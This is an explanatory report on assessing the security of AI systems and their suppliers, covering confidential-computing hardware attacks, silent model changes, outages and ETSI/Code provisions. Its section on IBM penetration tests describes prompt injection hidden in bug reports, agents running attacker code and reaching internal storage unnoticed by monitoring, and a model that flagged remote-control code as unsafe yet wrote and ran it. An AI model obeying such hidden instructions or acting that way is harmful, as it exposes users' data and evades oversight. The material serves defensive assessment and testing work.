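The post concedes that the second step, which most of the dispute is about, is a bit ambiguous. The same version of the policy excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request it for a limited time. Read literally, this could include a data-centre manager at Amazon or Google, in which case the policy does not cover the attack and has not been breached. On the opposing reading, an insider is normally an employee or contractor of the company itself. That seems the more natural meaning in a public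 promise, since few readers would expect an exception for "insiders" to cover executives at a rival that also rents computers to the company.

The third step is harder to judge because outsiders cannot easily check cloud companies' controls against dishonest staff. The companies do have such controls, and a theft would risk a ruinous scandal. The argument concerns what staff could do and does not allege that anyone has done it. Whichever reading of "insider" is right, protecting the weights from the hosts' staff depends mainly on the hosts themselves.

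#### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or in transit. To compute with the data, a processor has to decrypt it, and whoever controls the machine can then read it from memory. Confidential computing is a hardware feature meant to close this gap. The processor sets up a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts the area's memory with keys that never leave the chip. The host's operating system and administrators see only encrypted data. (Elivanova describes the technique as encrypting data during transmission, but ordinary web encryption already does that.)

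The customer also needs to know that the protected area is genuine. In a step called remote attestation, the chip computes a hash of the software inside the area and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one before sending the data or the key that decrypts the model. Recent NVIDIA GPUs also have a protected mode.

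If this worked perfectly, a host could run a model without being able to read it, so the first step of the argument about Anthropic's weights would fail. The customer would still have to trust the chipmaker and the software inside the protected area. The feature would not protect against outages, prompt injection or a careless administrator on the customer's side.

Researchers have broken the protection with cheap equipment. For BadRAM, published in December 2024, a European team altered a memory module so that it reported a false size, which gave them a second route to memory that AMD's processors were supposed to protect. AMD responded with firmware updates. Battering RAM, from 2025, uses a circuit board that costs about $50 and sits between the processor and the memory. The board behaves normally while the machine starts and checks its memory, then redirects protected addresses. The attack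 works against both Intel and AMD processors.

TEE.fail, which researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published in October 2025, extended such attacks to DDR5, the current generation of server memory. The team recorded traffic between processor and memory with less than $1,000 of equipment. The encryption they attacked always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled value, so they could use repetitions to work out secret keys, including attestation keys. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The team showed that this also undermines attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs.

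All three attacks need physical access or something close to it, and Intel and AMD exclude attacks through such hardware from the protections they promise. Confidential computing therefore remains useful against other customers and remote intruders, but it is much weaker against a host's technicians, who can open the server and are the people at issue in the dispute over weights.

### Silent changes to a hosted model

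A provider can change a hosted model's weights, safety policies or serving software without changing the address that customers call (*Test Before You Deploy*, 2026).

Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to notice. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token back, and recorded those numbers. Even an unchanged model gives slightly different values from one request to the next, partly because servers process requests in batches, so the method compares averages:

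S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in two sets of requests, and n is the number of tokens. A large S suggests that the model, or something around it, has changed. Hourly monitoring with this method costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. In tests on 290 deliberately altered models, the method also distinguished altered models from the originals better on average than the other two did, although its lead over the $332 method was small enough that it could be due to chance.

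The team then watched 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) from 10 providers for more than four months. They flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0, meaning that probabilities had shifted by a factor of about 2.7 on average, and was far above the endpoint's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints had a suspected change. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with openly published weights, which customers might have expected to be the most stable.

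Because the threshold was strict, smaller changes would have gone unnoticed, but no provider confirmed any of the 37 changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. At least one change, at the provider Chutes, looks like a superficial difference in how the system spells out tokens. The method can't distinguish a new model from a new graphics driver. It also needs numbers that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a successor that needs only the model's ordinary output, and reports using it on 131 endpoints.

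A model can also get worse without anyone meaning to change it. On 5 August 2025, a bug at Anthropic began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change greatly increased the share, which peaked at 16% on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Two more bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

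The share of requests misrouted depended heavily on which cloud service the customer used. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, so two operators could have reached opposite conclusions about the same model. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline in quality, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users' complaints led to the investigation.

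A similar failure occurred in 2026 in the software around the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three unrelated product changes in March and April each affected a different group of users. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, highlights one of them. Anthropic meant to clear the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that the API was unaffected and that all three problems were resolved by 20 April. Fixing the model version would not have protected an operator, because the model had not changed.

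### Outages and withdrawn models

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 19 and 20 October 2025 began with a fault in its DNS system. DNS is the internet's directory of addresses, which programs use to find a service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the fault left the entry for DynamoDB, a database service, empty in the company's Northern Virginia region.

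One program writes plans that list which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic, and three copies of a second program put the plans into effect. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the current one, but was then unusually delayed. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones. The delayed copy, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the new plan with its old one. The other copy then deleted that plan because it was old, along with its addresses. Engineers had to repair the result because the automation could not.

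DynamoDB was working again within three hours, but the whole disruption lasted fourteen and a half. The system that manages AWS's rented servers relies on DynamoDB and had lost contact with many of its machines. When it tried to reconnect to all of them, the attempts took so long that they timed out, and new attempts piled up. AWS had no established procedure for this. Servers that were already running kept working, but customers had trouble starting new ones until the following afternoon. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* lists Signal, Slack and Zoom among the affected services, along with thousands of websites and apps.

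Running a system in another region did not avoid every problem. For about an hour and a half, some customers could not log in to the AWS console in other regions because their sign-in depended on Virginia. A defect in Amazon Redshift, a data-analysis service, made it look up user groups in Virginia, so some customers in every region could not run queries. Customers also could not open support cases. AWS had moved the support system to another region as planned, but a component that supplied account data returned invalid data and locked out legitimate users. An operator could hardly have discovered these dependencies beforehand.

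A model can also become unavailable even when its servers are working. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from using that model and a related one, Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreign nationals in the US, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

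Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that the government has not published the order. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

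Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls after 18 days. Access returned on 1 July, though customers who used the model through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft waited somewhat longer. AWS's Bedrock documentation page for the model, *Claude Fable 5*, lists an end of life "no sooner than" 9 June 2027. Such a date indicates when the provider might retire a model in the normal course of business, so it did not help customers in this interruption.

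The restored model also behaved differently. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Fable 5 sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints within days about restricted coding and refusals of basic biology questions. An operator that had tested the model in June would have needed to retest it in July.

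### The arithmetic of availability

Providers express reliability as the share of time a service works. A year has 8,760 hours, so a service with 99.9% availability is down for 8.76 of them. The shop's chatbot needs a web server, an order database, a login service, a model gateway and the model's API, and it fails if any of them fails. If each has 99.9% availability and they fail independently, the chance that all five work at a given moment is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%. That comes to about 44 hours of downtime a year, even though every supplier has met its target.

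With a second model provider, the bot fails only if both are down. If the providers fail independently and each is available 99.9% of the time, the chance of that is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is about half a minute a year. But if both run in the same cloud region and the region itself is available 99.9% of the time, the region's outages alone take the bot down for 8.76 hours a year.

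| Arrangement | Availability | Expected downtime a year |
|---|---|---|
| One service | 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
| Five services, all needed | 99.5% | 44 hours |
| Two independent providers, either one enough | 99.9999% | 32 seconds |
| The same two providers, both needing one 99.9% region | 99.9% | 8.8 hours |

The half-minute estimate depends heavily on the providers failing independently. If just 1% of each provider's downtime has a shared cause, both are down together for more than five minutes a year, about ten times as long. The shop also needs something to switch between the providers. If that is a gateway with 99.9% availability, the bot is again down for at least 8.8 hours a year.

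These are long-run averages, and a single bad event can far exceed them. The AWS outage lasted as long as a service with 99.9% availability would be down in about 20 months. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, which is as much downtime as such a service would have in 49 years. A customer that reached the model through both Amazon and Google would have lost both routes at once. Switching to a different model would have kept the shop's bot running if somebody had already tested the bot's instructions on that model.

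## How to assess an AI system together with its dependencies

Many failures in outside components and cloud services do so much damage because of the customer's own setup, such as keys with too many permissions or automatic updates. An assessment therefore has to examine the connections between the parts as well as the parts themselves. Neither the Code nor the European standard prescribes an order for this work, but one workable order has eight steps, each with some basis in the provisions.

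| Step | Main provisions | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draw the boundary | 2.4, external components | Shall |
| 2. List the assets and their connections | 5.1, inventories | Shall |
| 3. Trace data, credentials and permissions | 2.6, permissions | Shall |
| 4. Write threats for each dependency | 3.1, threat modelling | Shall analyse threats, should review them regularly |
| 5. Record who can fix each threat | 3.3, risks that outside parties handle | Should |
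| 6. Test what the law and the contracts allow | 7.3, 9.1 and 9.2, testing; 9.3, sharing the findings | Shall test, should share |
| 7. Rate what remains | 3.1.3, choice of controls | Shall |
| 8. Set the events that reopen the assessment | 3.1.1, new settings; 11.2, major updates | Shall for settings, should for updates |

A hypothetical software firm with six employees provides letting agents with a chatbot that summarises the leases they upload and answers questions about them. The firm rents the model through an API, sends requests through a model gateway that it runs itself, and keeps the leases in rented cloud storage. Like the shop, the firm is both developer and system operator, because it has built a new AI system around somebody else's model.

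### Drawing the boundary

For each component, the firm can ask what would happen if it failed or an attacker controlled it. If the answer includes an exposed lease, a false summary or a stopped service, the component belongs in the assessment, whoever owns it. That covers the web application, the gateway, the hosted model, the storage, the login service and the library that extracts text from uploaded files. It also covers the build pipeline, which a small team can easily forget because customers never touch it. LiteLLM's attackers got in through a build tool in March and through an experimental internal platform in October.

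The chain of suppliers has no natural end, since the model company rents computers from a cloud company, which buys chips from somebody else. Assessors can sensibly stop at the first supplier the firm deals with directly and note whatever the firm knows about the companies behind it. These details can matter a great deal, because a single outage can stop both the model company's servers and the firm's storage if they are in the same cloud region.

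Under provision 2.4, anyone who uses an external component has to carry out an AI security risk assessment and due diligence "in line with their existing software development processes". A firm that already reviews each new library can add a few AI questions to that review, but the provision's wording gives little help to a firm with no such process.

Sotiropoulos recommends that an organisation take components only from approved sources, record each one's version, licence and history, and compare checksums to confirm that files are intact. For a chatbot, he adds automated scans of the packages and a review of the model's published benchmarks, unless the organisation runs its own. He also includes embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that a program can search it. These are easy to overlook because customers never see their output. An organisation can run checksums and scans on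 components it downloads, but not on a hosted model, because it doesn't have the model's files.

### Assets, data and permissions

Provision 5.1 requires an inventory that covers how assets depend on and connect to each other. The entry for the gateway would give its exact version, the server it runs on, the key it holds, the services it sends data to and the employee who looks after it.

The firm can start from records it already has. The lockfile lists its packages, and the cloud bill lists nearly every service it rents, including any left over from forgotten experiments. Free services won't appear on the bill, but a list of active keys may reveal a few more services.

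The next step is to trace one lease through the system. The web application puts the file in cloud storage, and the extraction library may leave a temporary copy on the server. The gateway passes the text to the model company and, depending on its settings, writes it to a log. The model company may keep the request for a month. The summary goes into a database, and backups duplicate most of this. There could be six copies of the lease, though a customer who asks the firm to delete it probably has one file in mind.

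The firm should assess credentials the same way, writing down what a thief could do with each key, which can be much more than the job the firm created it for. The chatbot has a tool that opens a customer's earlier leases, and the quickest way to build it is to give the chatbot a key to the whole storage account. This works in a demonstration, but it lets the model's output determine whose leases the tool opens, and text written by strangers can influence that output.

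Under 2.6, developers and operators have to limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs to function, and assess the risk of those permissions. In the firm's case, the web application should check which customer has logged in and give the tool a short-lived credential for that customer's folder only. A hidden instruction in a lease might still cause the model to request another customer's file, but the storage service would deny the request.

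The same reasoning applies to a model's unused functions, whose risk developers have to manage under 3.1.2. ETSI's example is a model that handles several kinds of input in a system that needs only one. If the firm sends only text, its application should reject images before they reach the model.

### Threats, and who can fix them

A useful description of a threat includes the attacker, the route and the result. "Gateway compromise" is too vague to test or fix. If the firm instead writes "An attacker publishes a malicious version of the gateway, our server installs it overnight, and it copies every lease that passes through", it can see that it should stop installing versions overnight.

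Threat modelling under provision 3.1 should address AI-specific attacks, including data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. In model inversion, an attacker works out facts about the training data from the model's answers. In membership inference, the attacker learns only whether a particular record was in the training data. The firm doesn't train models, so all three attacks mainly concern the model company, but they would also concern the firm if it fine-tuned a model on its customers' leases. A threat model that covered only these attacks would miss nearly all the likely threats to the firm, including those involving the storage key.

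The firm can draw its threats from published sources. Sotiropoulos points chatbot makers to the Top 10 list for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. For small teams that build models, he suggests a lightweight exercise that uses either OWASP's larger AI Exchange or MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

Checking dependencies one at a time can miss some of the worst threats, which need two of them. A model that follows hidden instructions and a storage key that grants too much access are each a minor problem alone, but together they let a stranger read other people's leases. Eight dependencies make 28 possible pairs, but most pairs have no connection in the inventory, so the firm can check the rest in an afternoon.

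For each threat, the firm then records who can remove the cause and who can limit the damage. These are often different people. Only the gateway's maintainers can secure their release system, but the firm can wait a few days before installing a new version, unless the version fixes an urgent flaw. Only the model company can make the model better at ignoring hidden instructions, and it may not be able to solve the problem completely, but the firm can limit the harm a successful instruction could do.

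The record also shows where the firm needs the outside assurance recommended in 3.3. An entry is an open item if it lists "the supplier" as the only one who can act and there is no evidence that the supplier has done so.

### Testing

Unauthorised access to a computer is a crime in the UK and many other countries, and renting a service doesn't give the customer the right to attack it. The firm can test its own code, its own copy of the gateway and the settings of its cloud account. It can send the hosted model difficult documents if the model company's terms allow this. Without permission, it can't try to break into the model company's servers or test whether the storage provider isolates its customers from one another, so it has to rely on the suppliers' evidence.

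A separate copy of the system, filled with made-up leases, lets the firm test without putting real ones at risk. Five tests would cover most of its threat list:

- Log in as one customer and ask the chatbot for another customer's lease. Then try the chatbot's storage credential on that lease directly, without the model.
- Hide harmless instructions in some leases and see whether the summaries change.
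- Have the model summarise 50 leases whose key dates and clauses the firm already knows.
- From the server that processes uploads, try to reach an internet address that it has no reason to contact.
- Restore the leases from a backup, and run the chatbot on a second model.

The firm uses the third test to meet 7.3, which requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. ETSI doesn't explain whether "re-run" means repeating the model company's evaluations or doing one's own. An outsider often can't repeat the original evaluations, because the company may not have published the questions. The firm's own test is also more useful, since a high score on a mathematics benchmark is little evidence that a model will notice a break clause.

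Results from the second test are easy to overrate. If a hidden instruction succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. So if the firm tries 100 instructions and none works, the success rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. That limit applies only to attacks like the ones the firm tried, and a real attacker can keep changing the wording until something works.

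As a developer, the firm has to test models, applications and systems in a security assessment before releasing them (9.1). As an operator, it has to test before deployment, with support from developers (9.2), and it should use independent testers who know its kind of system (9.2.1). Developers should share their findings with operators (9.3). The model company's results would help the firm decide which hidden instructions to try, but sharing them is only a recommendation, so the firm may never see them.

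#### What a test of the model alone misses

In a model-only test, assessors send prompts to a model and examine its answers. This can show that the firm's model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in a lease, but not that the storage key opens every folder, that the gateway logs leases in plain text, or that the upload server can send files anywhere on the internet.

Testing a model alone can also overstate the risk. A model may fail a test badly when the failure hardly matters in the full system, because the surrounding software gives it nothing to misuse. Provision 9.1 covers "models, applications and systems", so a developer that releases a whole application and tests only its model hasn't met the requirement.

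### Two penetration tests by IBM Research

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two that IBM Research carried out in 2025 on unnamed proprietary AI agent products. Earlier research had focused on open-source agents. Companies that sell agents usually have stricter coding standards and formal security reviews, so one might expect their products to resist attacks better.

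The first product was an assistant that fixes bugs in code on GitHub. When the owner of a repository put a special tag on a bug report, one or more AI agents read the report and the code and located the fault. If the owner had turned on editing, further agents wrote possible fixes, and a language model picked one for a developer to approve. The testers had the source code and a diagram of the infrastructure, and they worked on a copy outside the live service. They considered an attacker who could only read a repository and write bug reports, and another who could also change its code.

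The weaker attacker could succeed because the assistant often accepted a bug report as correct even when it contradicted the code. The attacker could also hide instructions in the raw text the assistant received, so that they did not appear on the web page the owner read. The assistant's detailed replies helped attackers improve failed attempts, and anyone could practise first on their own repository.

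The assistant could run a limited set of commands, which its developers had chosen largely from those it used often in benchmark tests. Some of these commands could start other programs, which let the testers run their own code in the assistant's container. From there they could connect to a server outside the company and reach internal resources, including cloud storage that held copies of subscribed repositories. An attack that began with one bug report could therefore expose code from unrelated repositories.

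The models ran in separate, isolated cloud instances. This isolation did not protect the storage, because the storage could be reached from the container where the assistant used its tools.

The second product was a platform on which users build chatbot agents from ready-made tools and publish them. Here the attacker was an ordinary user. Two of the tools ran Python code on the platform's servers. When the testers asked an agent using the first tool for code that would give them remote control, the model flagged that the code might be unsafe but still wrote and ran it. The second tool had a debugging page that ran a user's code without involving the model, so even a model that refused every dangerous request would not have prevented this attack.

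The platform's container could contact any address on the internet. It held certificates and the addresses of internal services, which could help an intruder get further into the system. Its storage also kept files from earlier sessions, so one user might have been able to read another's files.

#### What the developers had relied on

After the tests, Eykholt and colleagues asked the development teams which protections they already had. The team behind the GitHub assistant replied that users who tag a bug report are "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". Such consent is a poor safeguard when the user can't see the instructions. It also means that tagging a report counts as agreement to things hardly any user would have imagined, such as opening the company's storage to a stranger.

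The developers had also assumed that their cloud infrastructure, which had logging and monitoring, was secure enough because it already hosted other applications. But an ordinary application offers a fixed set of functions, whereas an agent can write new code in response to what it reads. The monitoring didn't flag the testers' activity because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address.

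This second assumption is probably more common, and it seems reasonable. A company that has run a cluster safely for years has evidence that the cluster is safe for the workloads it has been running. But under the eight steps, adding an agent should have reopened the assessment of the infrastructure.

Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating all code that an agent runs as untrusted, blocking outgoing connections except to approved addresses, and tying access to the user and the task. They also want records of what the agent did and why, which the products they tested didn't always keep. For the lease firm, the restrictions would mean opening uploads in a container with no internet access and no files except the current customer's.

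#### How far two cases go

Two cases are enough to show that a formal review process doesn't reliably catch these faults, but not how common the faults are. The paper doesn't explain how IBM came to test these two products or how many others had passed similar tests. It also doesn't put open-source and proprietary agents through the same test, so its finding that the two have similar weaknesses is based only on resemblance.

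The tests are also more than a year old, and models change every few months. A newer model might resist hidden instructions better, but it wouldn't close an open network connection or delete old files, so the findings on isolation should stay valid longer. The researchers passed their findings to the people responsible, but they report no retest.

To find out whether agents had improved since, they studied the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can operate a user's computer. It had many more defences, including containers for its tools, but its main session still ran outside any sandbox by default, usually with all the user's rights. Its permission rules were also complicated enough that users could easily get them wrong. A review of one open-source program is weak evidence about whether proprietary products have improved, although OpenClaw is influential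 and companies copy from it.

### Rating what remains

The lease firm's results might look like this after it has fixed what it can.

| Dependency | Threat | Who can act | Test result | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | The chatbot's key opens every customer's leases | The firm | Failed at first, passed once the key covered one folder | Low |
| Model gateway | A malicious update copies leases and the model key | Maintainers can prevent it, the firm can delay updates | The firm's copy has a fixed version and requires a login; the firm can't test the maintainers' release system | Medium |
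| Hosted model | Hidden text in a lease changes the summary | The model company can reduce it, the firm can limit the harm | 4 of 100 planted instructions worked, but none opened another customer's file | High |
| Hosted model | An unannounced change makes summaries worse | The model company can give notice, the firm can check | 48 of 50 leases correct, kept as a baseline | Medium |
| Extraction library | A malicious file runs code on the server | Maintainers can fix it, the firm can isolate it | The container could reach neither the internet nor other customers' files | Low |
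| Cloud region | An outage stops the storage and the model together | The firm, if it pays for a second region | Restoring from backup took five hours | Medium |

The rating is high even though no lease leaked, because a landlord could hide a line in a lease that makes the chatbot leave out a rent increase, and the letting agent might then advise a tenant based on the summary. Four successes in 100 attempts are consistent with a true rate between about 1% and 10%. The firm can reduce the harm by showing the original clauses next to each summary, but it can't remove the cause, so its customers need to know about this unresolved threat.

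Many organisations rate a risk by scoring its likelihood and its impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. This is quick, but it can give the same rating to risks that differ greatly in importance. A leak of every lease might score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, while a summary with untidy formatting might score 5 and 1, so both are rated 5. Reporting the two scores separately, with a sentence of explanation, avoids this problem and takes little extra work.

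Under 3.1.3, operators choose their controls based on several considerations, including cost and the organisation's risk tolerance. The firm may therefore decide that a second cloud region is too expensive and accept occasional outages. It should record who made that decision and when, because the reasons may no longer hold once it has ten times as many customers.

### When to reopen the assessment

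An assessment describes a system as it is on the day of the test. Provision 3.1.1 requires a new review of threats after a change of settings, and 11.2 recommends that developers treat a major update to an AI system as a new version of a model and repeat the security testing.

ETSI doesn't define "major", so the firm needs its own rule. A reasonable one would cover a different model or model version, a new tool, any wider permission and a change in where the leases are sent. It should probably also cover a rewritten system prompt, since a few words can alter how the model treats instructions in a document. It wouldn't need to cover cosmetic changes, such as a new colour for the chat window. The firm only needs to redo the affected rows, so a gateway update wouldn't require another backup test.

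Other triggers come from outside, such as a supplier's report of a break-in or new contract terms on how long the model company keeps requests. Some changes are unannounced, as the monitoring of hosted models showed. Running the 50 known leases through the chatbot every week would catch a large drop in quality but not a small one. If the model normally gets 48 right, a score of 46 could easily be due to chance, but 35 would be hard to explain that way.

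Provision 11.3 recommends that developers support operators with measures such as preview access to new models and versioned APIs, which let a customer stay on a known version while testing the next one.

How often to run routine checks depends on the system's risk. Sotiropoulos takes "regularly" to mean anything from continuous or daily checks for high-risk systems to quarterly or annual checks for low-risk ones. Each trigger also needs someone responsible for responding to it. LiteLLM had listed its exposed master key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.

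### Checking conformity with the standard

The eight steps help the firm decide whether its system is secure enough. A customer might also ask whether the firm conforms to EN 304 223, and answering that requires an agreed way of checking.

ETSI refers readers of the standard to a companion specification, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating AI systems against the provisions. In January 2026, techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, said in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that this document was still in development. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) instead gives examples of how to implement the provisions. Sotiropoulos deliberately leaves out how to verify conformity, on the grounds that standards bodies have a separate process for that and that assurance and certification companies have a key role.

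A checking method matters because many of the provisions depend on judgement. The inventory has to be "comprehensive", and a lot of information has to reach end-users "in an accessible way". If the firm lists its model provider but not the cloud provider behind it, one assessor might pass the inventory and another might fail it, and without an agreed method neither would be wrong. Even if TS 104 216 were published, it wouldn't bind anyone automatically, because the standard lists it among references that are not required for conformance.

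#### Continuous auditing

A different ETSI committee has published a general method for checking AI systems against any set of requirements. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (ETSI TS 104 008, 2026) replaces occasional audits with continuous automated checks. ETSI (2026) argued in its announcement that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for systems that change through updates, retraining and new data.

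The organisation first decides which standards, laws and internal rules apply. It then turns each requirement into a metric that software can measure and sets a threshold for it. For 2.6, the lease firm might count the credentials that can open more than one customer's folder and set the limit at zero. Software collects the measurements, compares them with the thresholds and updates a report on the system's status. If a check fails, the firm makes a correction, and the next round of measurements shows whether it worked. A round can start on a schedule, after an update, or in response to a problem such as a security anomaly or a drop in performance.

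The report can lead to three kinds of judgement. In a self-assessment, the provider reviews its own results and records its status. In a third-party assessment, an outside body gets access to the results and evidence. A certification body can also audit the report and issue a certificate. ETSI envisages a "living certificate" that the certifier's systems could renew or revoke automatically as new data arrives.

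The method suits requirements that a program can measure. It would have caught the firm's over-broad storage key on the day somebody created it, whereas an annual audit might have taken eleven months. It is much less suited to judging whether a threat model contains the right threats. The audited organisation also leads the choice of measurements, and a badly chosen measurement will stay within its limit while something else goes wrong. The GitHub assistant's infrastructure had monitoring too, but it was set up to detect the wrong kind of attacker. ETSI requires stakeholders to approve the measurements beforehand, but this helps only if some of them know enough to object.

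The firm's software also cannot measure what happens inside its suppliers. A newer specification, TS 104 033, sets baseline security requirements for the computing platforms that host AI training and inference, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026). Customers could use it as a common list of questions for cloud companies, but they would still depend on those companies for the answers.

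TS 104 008 is also optional. ETSI presents it as one way to meet the aims of the EU AI Act and acknowledges that the Act doesn't require this approach.

### The cost for a small team

ETSI intends continuous auditing for all types of organisation, but the mandatory prerequisites would be too much for most small ones. They include a "deep and current" understanding of the applicable standards and laws, in-depth knowledge of the algorithms, a company-wide AI literacy programme and infrastructure for continuous monitoring. A firm of any size that rents its model can't have in-depth knowledge of how that model works. It could still apply the basic idea by scheduling a few scripts to list over-broad credentials, check that storage isn't public, and run the 50 known leases.

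Sotiropoulos is more realistic about small teams. He accepts written coding standards, code reviews and mentoring in place of formal courses in secure coding. They can follow new threats through free newsletters and community forums, and log important developments to discuss with colleagues. In his scenario of a small organisation that builds its own language model, the team doesn't need a formal risk management framework and can describe its risk assessments on an internal wiki page.

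His scaling isn't consistent, though. The chatbot scenario covers a large enterprise, a hospital, a local council and a small retailer, and he suggests that all of them implement the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Taken literally, this advice would give a shop with one programmer a heavier process than a team that trains language models. Organisations can meet the Code without following his examples, so the shop could use the wiki page instead.

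For the lease firm, the first five steps mostly require time rather than money. A programmer who knows the system could probably do a useful first version in a few days, and narrowing the storage key's access, the most valuable fix in the results, might take one more. Independent testers are likely to be the largest expense. Because they are recommended rather than required, a firm with little money can leave them out, but it would then depend on the people who built the system to notice their own mistakes.

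It makes sense for a small organization to do less paperwork, but a failure there can still cause a lot of harm. A company with six employees can hold thousands of leases, with names, addresses and rents. How much testing an AI system needs depends more on what the data is worth to a thief and what the system has permission to do than on the number of employees.

Eykholt and colleagues doubt that more instructions to build securely will help, because AI agents now have a larger attack surface than a typical developer understands. They want researchers to supply ready-made protection, such as a hardened sandbox that a programmer can add with a simple API call. This would save a small team a lot of work, but the team would need to add the sandbox to its inventory of outside components.

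## What evidence suppliers can give about their own security

The lease firm is responsible to its customers for the whole chatbot, including the parts it isn't allowed to test. For those parts, it needs assurance, which is evidence that a supplier's security is what the supplier says it is. Suppliers write most of this evidence themselves or pay someone else to write it.

### What the Code asks for

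Provision 2.7 of the Code requires ("shall") due diligence on outside providers but doesn't list what it must include. Sotiropoulos suggests that chatbot makers ask their cloud, model and other providers for evidence that those providers follow the Code. There is no agreed method for checking conformity yet, so that evidence will usually be the provider's own word. The Code recommends ("should") but doesn't require assurance from outside parties who are responsible for a risk (3.3) and suitable cloud contracts (6.6).

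Provision 7.2 is stricter. An operator can skip the assurance in 3.3 and still meet the Code, but every requirement in 7.2 is a "shall". An operator that uses a model or component that is "not well-documented or secured" must be able to justify the choice in writing, for example because nobody else supplies it. It must also have a risk assessment and mitigating controls (7.2.1) and share the documentation with end-users in an accessible way (7.2.2).

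It is unclear how much documentation is enough. Model companies rarely publish a full list of their training data, so on a strict reading nearly every commercial chatbot would need a written justification. Sotiropoulos seems to have worse cases in mind. One of his examples is a fraud-detection model, taken from a public website, that has no documentation and whose developer can't provide any. The operator justifies using it on the grounds that it raises fewer false alarms than competing models.

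That explains why the operator wants the model, but it is no reason to trust the model. Protection has to come from the controls. In this example, they include scanning the file for hidden code, trying the model on low-risk cases first, and contracting former members of the team that built it to help with testing. Few small firms could arrange such a contract.

### Questionnaires, certificates and test reports

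A security questionnaire shows what a supplier is willing to state in writing. Nobody checks the answers, and even an honest one can be wrong. If a customer had asked LiteLLM in the summer of 2026 whether it revoked exposed keys, the company would probably have said yes, although its leaked master key still worked. Questions that require a specific fact, such as how many employees can read customers' requests, are harder to answer without thinking. All answers go out of date when the supplier changes its staff or systems, and suppliers seldom send corrections.

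Suppliers can also provide certificates and audit reports, for which an outside examiner assesses their security. ISO certificates are based on international standards, while a SOC 2 report comes from an accounting firm that applies criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

| Document | What the auditor examines | Period |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 certificate | Whether the company has a working system for managing information security | Three years, with yearly checks |
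| ISO 42001 certificate | Whether it has a working system for managing its AI, including policies, responsibilities and impact assessments | Three years, with yearly checks |
| SOC 2 report, Type 1 | Whether its security controls are suitably designed | A single date |
| SOC 2 report, Type 2 | Whether those controls also worked in practice | Usually the past three to twelve months |

A Type 2 report is generally the most informative because the auditor looks at records of what staff actually did. But auditors work from samples. If a supplier handled 60 exposed keys in a year and forgot to revoke one of them, an auditor who checks 15 at random has only a 25% chance of finding it.

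The scope of a certificate or audit report matters as much as its result. An ISO certificate may cover one office or product but not the service the firm uses. A SOC 2 report can leave out the supplier's own suppliers, so a model company's report may not cover the cloud company whose machines run the model. A SOC 2 report also lists controls that the customer has to operate, such as guarding its keys, and a reader who looks only for a clean opinion will miss them.

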